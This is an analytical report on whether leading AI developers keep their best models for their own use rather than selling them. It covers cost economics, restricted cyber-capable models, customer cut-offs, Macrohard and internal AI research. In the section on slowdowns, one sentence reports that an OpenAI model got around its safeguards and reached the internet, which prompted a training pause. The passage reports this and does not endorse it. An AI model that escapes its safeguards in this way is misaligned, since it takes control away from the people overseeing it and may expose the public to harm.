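The result also depends on who else has good AI, since both sides of a deal bear transaction costs. Suppose the developer, as the buyer, and its supplier each bear 5 of *t*, and the supplier adds its share to its price. Suppose also that the developer's AI cuts every coordination cost it handles by 80%, so *a* falls from 0.05 to 0.01. If only the developer has the AI, its share of *t* falls to 1 and the supplier's stays at 5, for a total of 6. The best size rises from 100 tasks to 300, and the developer does everything itself. If suppliers have equally good AI, *t* falls to 2 and the best size is 100, the same as before anyone had AI.

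A developer that keeps its AI to itself therefore has more reason to expand, since other firms remain slow and expensive to deal with. But this advantage lasts only until those firms can get similar AI elsewhere, which in late 2026 would probably take months rather than years. The developer would then be doing 200 tasks itself that it could pay other firms less to do.

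## What have AI developers done so far?

In 2025 and 2026 the leading developers mostly sold their best models, whereas a developer that followed the argument would keep its best model away from customers. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which were at or near the top of the public rankings in late 2026, were both on sale. But both companies restricted some models, cut off some customers and used models that outsiders had never tried.

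In July 2026, Altman said he wanted to put very capable AI in everyone's hands and called concentration of power with AI "a terrifying thing", according to Big Technology. In November, he told a podcast that it would not be good for OpenAI alone to have the technology, and that several competing AI companies would be better for society (NDTV's *Sam Altman On Why He Has Become A "Bad Guy"*).

These statements do not rule out restricting who can buy access to AI. OpenAI could make AI available to everyone through ChatGPT and still stop selling access to companies that build competing products. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* notes that the principles Altman published in April 2026 promise people access to AI but do not mention a choice of suppliers. In the fifth principle, OpenAI also reserves the right to change course.

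The companies' actions are better evidence, although most of them have several possible explanations. A developer may withhold a model because it is dangerous or because there is too little compute to serve everyone. The developer may also be trying to win customers in one market, which is ordinary product competition, or to get so far ahead in AI that nobody can catch up.

| Act | Date | What the developer kept or sold | Stated reason | Other explanations |
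|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude | June 2025 | Kept back capacity, then restored it in July | OpenAI might buy Windsurf; compute was short | Competition with Claude Code |
| Anthropic ends OpenAI's access to Claude | August 2025 | Kept Claude from a rival developer | OpenAI broke the terms of service | Slowing a rival down |
| xAI announces Macrohard | August 2025 | Planned to sell software made entirely by AI | AI should be able to simulate software companies | Publicity and recruitment |
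| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Sold it to a few organisations | It was too good at finding security flaws | Marketing, scarce compute |
| OpenAI drops video generation | By April 2026 | Gave up a product | Too little compute for everything | Better prospects in business software |
| OpenAI gives notice to the coding tool Cursor | August 2026 | Planned to withdraw its models, but agreed in December to keep selling | It did not trust the new owner, SpaceX | Rivalry, bargaining |
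| OpenAI limits GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities | September 2026 | Sold the model without them | Risk of misuse | Marketing |
| OpenAI publishes 722 mathematics papers | October 2026 | Gave away the papers and kept the model | Sharing progress in mathematics | Publicity, an unfinished model |
| Anthropic delays training its next model | November 2026 | Kept selling existing models | Security and alignment | Cost, politics |

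### Models that few people can use

Anthropic said in April 2026 that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because it was too good at finding weaknesses in software. HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe* reports that 11 organisations got access, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Nvidia and the bank JPMorgan Chase. They could use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers found them.

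This list is hard to reconcile with an attempt to get ahead of everyone. Google trains some of the best competing models, so a developer trying to keep a lead would not normally give Google its strongest model. However, Google and Amazon also own part of Anthropic and supply much of its computing, so Anthropic had commercial reasons to include them. Scarce compute may also have been a factor, since Anthropic charged five times as much for Mythos Preview as for Claude Opus 4.6. But a shortage would not explain why Anthropic chose organisations whose software many other people rely on.

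Altman called the restriction "fear-based marketing". He compared Anthropic to someone who announces he has built a bomb and then offers to sell people a shelter for $100 million. He also said that some people had long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a smaller group, though he accepted that OpenAI would have to release some dangerous models differently.

OpenAI did so less than five months later. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities. In November OpenAI launched a separate model, GPT-6 Cyber, and rated its hacking ability "Critical", the highest level on the company's risk scale, according to a headline listed with Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026).

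Safety explains Astra's restrictions better than it explains those on Mythos Preview. OpenAI withheld one dangerous ability and sold the rest, which would do little to save compute or keep it ahead in programming. Anthropic withheld the whole model, including its programming skills. Whatever the reason for the restriction, this let Anthropic's engineers work with a better model than most of their competitors had. If the reason was safety, Anthropic should sell those programming skills once it can block the dangerous uses. If it doesn't, strategic advantage would be the better explanation.

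OpenAI published mathematics papers written by a model that it had not released. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) says that the papers include claims about some famous problems, and that OpenAI warned of possible errors in results that a computer had not checked. Publishing the papers openly is almost the reverse of using an AI privately for profit. However, pure mathematics rarely earns money directly, and the papers were good publicity for a company preparing to sell shares.

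How long OpenAI takes to release the mathematics model should help distinguish the explanations. A delay of about six months, as with GPT-4, would be normal. Strategic advantage would become a more likely explanation if OpenAI withheld the model for a year or two after making it safe to sell, despite having enough compute to serve customers, and meanwhile used it for profitable work of its own.

Abramovitch says that developers already keep models in-house for longer than safety testing requires. He gives no figures, and long delays are not new. The best models on sale also change every few weeks, which makes it unlikely that every developer is holding back a much better one.

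### Products that compete with customers

Developers compete with companies that buy their models. Anthropic sells Claude Code to programmers and Claude Design to designers, and OpenAI has put its programming tool, Codex, into a larger ChatGPT application. Many companies offer similar products that run on Claude or GPT models.

Ordinary product competition explains most of this. Both developers kept selling their models to the makers of competing tools, so they earned money whichever tool a programmer chose. Customers would have more reason to worry if Anthropic put a new model in Claude Code months before selling it to other toolmakers, without a safety reason, or charged them so much for access that they could make no profit. Besanson found no public evidence of such favouritism.

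Compute limits how many markets a developer can enter. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, OpenAI's president told Kantrowitz that the company had two main priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems for people at work. It did not expect to have enough compute for even those two. It gave up video generation, although to Kantrowitz it had appeared to be winning among consumers. A developer about to replace one industry after another would not have to choose so carefully.

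Brockman also said OpenAI was putting AI in customers' hands because, to improve it further, the company needed to see how people used it at work. This agrees with Reed's view that AI lacks practice at most jobs. A developer that stopped selling would lose this feedback from customers.

Software companies have also lasted longer than Altman expected. TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* reports that he thought GPT-4 would soon lead to much more disruption, including for software businesses. By August 2026 he was instead predicting a boom in new small businesses. His earlier mistake is a reason to be careful with the new prediction, but it also suggests that people at the leading developers have tended to overestimate how fast good models displace firms.

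There is little evidence that AI developers are starting to compete in industries other than software. Abramovitch points to Anthropic's purchase of Coefficient Bio, which he thinks could help it discover drugs. But Anthropic has sold a version of Claude for laboratories and drug companies since October 2025, and the purchase might simply improve that product. The purchase would look more like a move into the drug industry if Anthropic began to patent its own drugs and pay for clinical trials.

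Google's parent company, Alphabet, has gone further. It owns Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs. In May 2024, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic announced AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together. Isomorphic could use it commercially, but at first outside scientists could use it only for non-commercial work, through a website with a daily limit. DeepMind published the code that November, again for non-commercial use.

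AlphaFold 3 is the best example so far of a developer keeping a valuable model for its own business in another industry. Universities could use it for research but drug companies could not, and neither scarce compute nor safety explains the difference. Even so, Isomorphic signed partnerships with Eli Lilly and Novartis instead of trying to replace the drug companies. Both had the laboratories and clinical trial experience that it lacked. Other groups published models with similar abilities within about six months, so the advantage from this model did not last long.

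Abramovitch also mentions rumours that Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a developer that former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, trades on financial markets with its own AI. SSI said at the start that it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so it has few other ways to earn money. If the rumours are true, SSI is doing what the argument predicts, but it has no customers to lose by doing so. Abramovitch adds that other developers work with existing trading firms, which is closer to selling their AI's labour.

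### Who may buy access

AI developers' terms of service forbid customers to use a developer's model to build a rival. AI Central's *Access Revoked* says that Anthropic's terms prohibit building competing AI systems. OpenAI and Musk's company xAI have similar terms, according to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*.

These terms are meant to stop distillation, so they mainly protect the developer's lead in AI, but they could also be used to protect its other products. In 2025 Anthropic's terms also barred customers from using Claude to build "a competing product or service". Read literally, that includes a programming tool that competes with Claude Code, and the ban widens with every new market Anthropic enters. Anthropic has not enforced it that way against the programming tool Cursor. If Anthropic launched an accounting product and then used this clause to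 cut off makers of accounting software, it would be doing much what the argument predicts.

In the known cases, developers cut off customers because of the customers' ties to a rival developer. Anthropic limited Windsurf's access to Claude in June 2025, when OpenAI was reportedly thinking of buying Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI and that compute was short. OpenAI's deal fell through, and in July Cognition, a smaller company that makes an AI programmer, bought Windsurf. Anthropic then restored Windsurf's access. Compute was still short, and Cognition also competed with Claude Code, so Anthropic had probably limited access mainly because of OpenAI.

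Anthropic ended OpenAI's access to Claude two months after limiting Windsurf's. AI Central reports that OpenAI's employees had used Claude for internal comparisons before launching an important model. It is hard to tell whether Anthropic was competing over products or trying to protect a lead, since both companies sell models to the same customers.

In August 2026, SpaceX, which had already absorbed xAI, bought Cursor for $60 billion. OpenAI then gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would provide no new ones before then. OpenAI said that Musk's companies had broken contracts before, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI trained its models on OpenAI's outputs.

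Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said he had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure" for his business, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. But he said OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic. Programmers could still have used them in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly or going through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services. Anthropic, a rival supplier, weakened the effect of OpenAI's refusal to sell by promising to keep adding compute for Claude in Cursor (Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*).

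OpenAI did not go through with the cut-off. On 12 November it extended Cursor's access without setting a new end date, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. By then Cursor had become Grok Build. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the tool will offer OpenAI's GPT-6 models, including Astra, and that the agreement contains stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs.

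OpenAI did not explain why it changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats two guesses by the technology site TechCrunch, that OpenAI wanted more revenue before selling shares and that SpaceX hoped to rent it computing. The revenue does not seem enough to explain the change on its own. Cursor's annualised revenue was about $4 billion, and 5% of that, or $200 million, would be only about 0.3% of OpenAI's revenue even if OpenAI received all of it. Computing could matter much more, because Anthropic reportedly pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for it, or $15 billion a year. If OpenAI soon rents a SpaceX data centre, the guess about computing will look more likely.

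The new protections on outputs suggest that OpenAI was really worried about distillation. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to weaken a competitor's programming tool, it would have had little reason to add Astra. The case is also a poor test of whether a developer would give up substantial revenue to harm a rival, because the sums involved were small.

### Macrohard

Musk has stated the most explicit plan to replace software firms with AI. In August 2025 he invited people to join xAI and build "a purely AI software company called Macrohard", a joke on Microsoft's name. He reasoned that because companies such as Microsoft do not manufacture hardware themselves, AI should in principle be able to simulate them entirely.

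In March 2026, Elon Musk described Macrohard as a joint project between xAI and his car company, Tesla. xAI's model, Grok, would direct a second AI that watches a computer screen and operates the keyboard and mouse. Such a system could do office work with the programs people already use, so it would threaten office workers first, and it might even need Microsoft's products to do their jobs.

Macrohard has apparently not replaced any software company. The Standard lists some of SpaceX's AI products in December 2026, including the Grok chatbot, Grok Build and a workplace agent called Grok Bot. These compete with other companies' software as ordinary products. Macrohard would have carried out its plan if AI had designed, written, sold and supported a product that took many customers from Microsoft, with hardly any people involved.

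SpaceX's purchase of Cursor is more informative than the announcement. If xAI's models could have simulated a software company, SpaceX could have copied Cursor cheaply. Instead, it paid about 15 times Cursor's annualised revenue. It gained users, engineers and a well-known product, complementary assets that better programming does not provide. It may also have wanted data, since Abramovitch points out that Cursor can record which code changes programmers prefer and use this to train models. SpaceX still sells competitors' models through Cursor. Although SpaceX has the most ambitious plan, it has so far behaved like a developer trying to catch up in an existing market.

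### AI in the developers' own research

Internal use has grown most in AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude led, so the ratings could be too high or too low, and outsiders cannot repeat the measurement.

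OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it has built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still choose what to study. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that a person had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI's figures describe how long and how independently an AI can work, while Anthropic's describes how much of the company's research AI does, so comparing them does not show which company is ahead.

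Anthropic has also found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. This can be true even if AI leads 26% of the research, because that research may be easier or less important than the rest, and the work that people still do can hold everything up. Without such a doubling, the internal advantage is less valuable than one might infer from that share. The figures also don't show that either company is hoarding AI, since both sell models that help outsiders with research. It would be more informative to compare how much research the best unreleased model can lead with how much the best model on sale can.

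Some results come from models that few or no outsiders can use. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes how Claude Mythos 5 designed quantum circuits for eight kinds of computation. The model proposed a design, an automatic test scored it, and the model tried again without human help. Some of its circuits were at least ten times better than published ones. Unreleased Claude models also helped develop an algorithm related to a widely used kind of encryption. Anthropic announced both results, but a developer could keep a future result secret, and outsiders might not know.

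Both leading developers also slowed their own work in 2026. In September, OpenAI paused the training and testing of most of its strongest models after one got around its safeguards and reached the internet. OpenAI says the pause weakened its position against competitors. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model until at least January and adopted its voluntary 14-day wait, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

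UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. A developer racing for a decisive strategic advantage would be unlikely to do this. But Anthropic continued its smaller research projects, which will make up for part of the delay.

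There may also be financial reasons for the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* cites the Semafor editor Reed Albergotti, who thinks slowing down helps developers because each new model costs more than the last and investors want to see profits. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day it announced the delay, but this only weakly supports his view, because a broker recommended the shares that day and they also joined a major stock index.

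Amodei says that Anthropic will wait beyond January if its security is not good enough by then. If it waits while a competitor sells a better model, safety will be a much more convincing explanation for the delay than cost, because Anthropic's customers could leave for the competitor. The developers could avoid that pressure by agreeing to slow down together, but competition authorities might treat such an agreement as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be legal.
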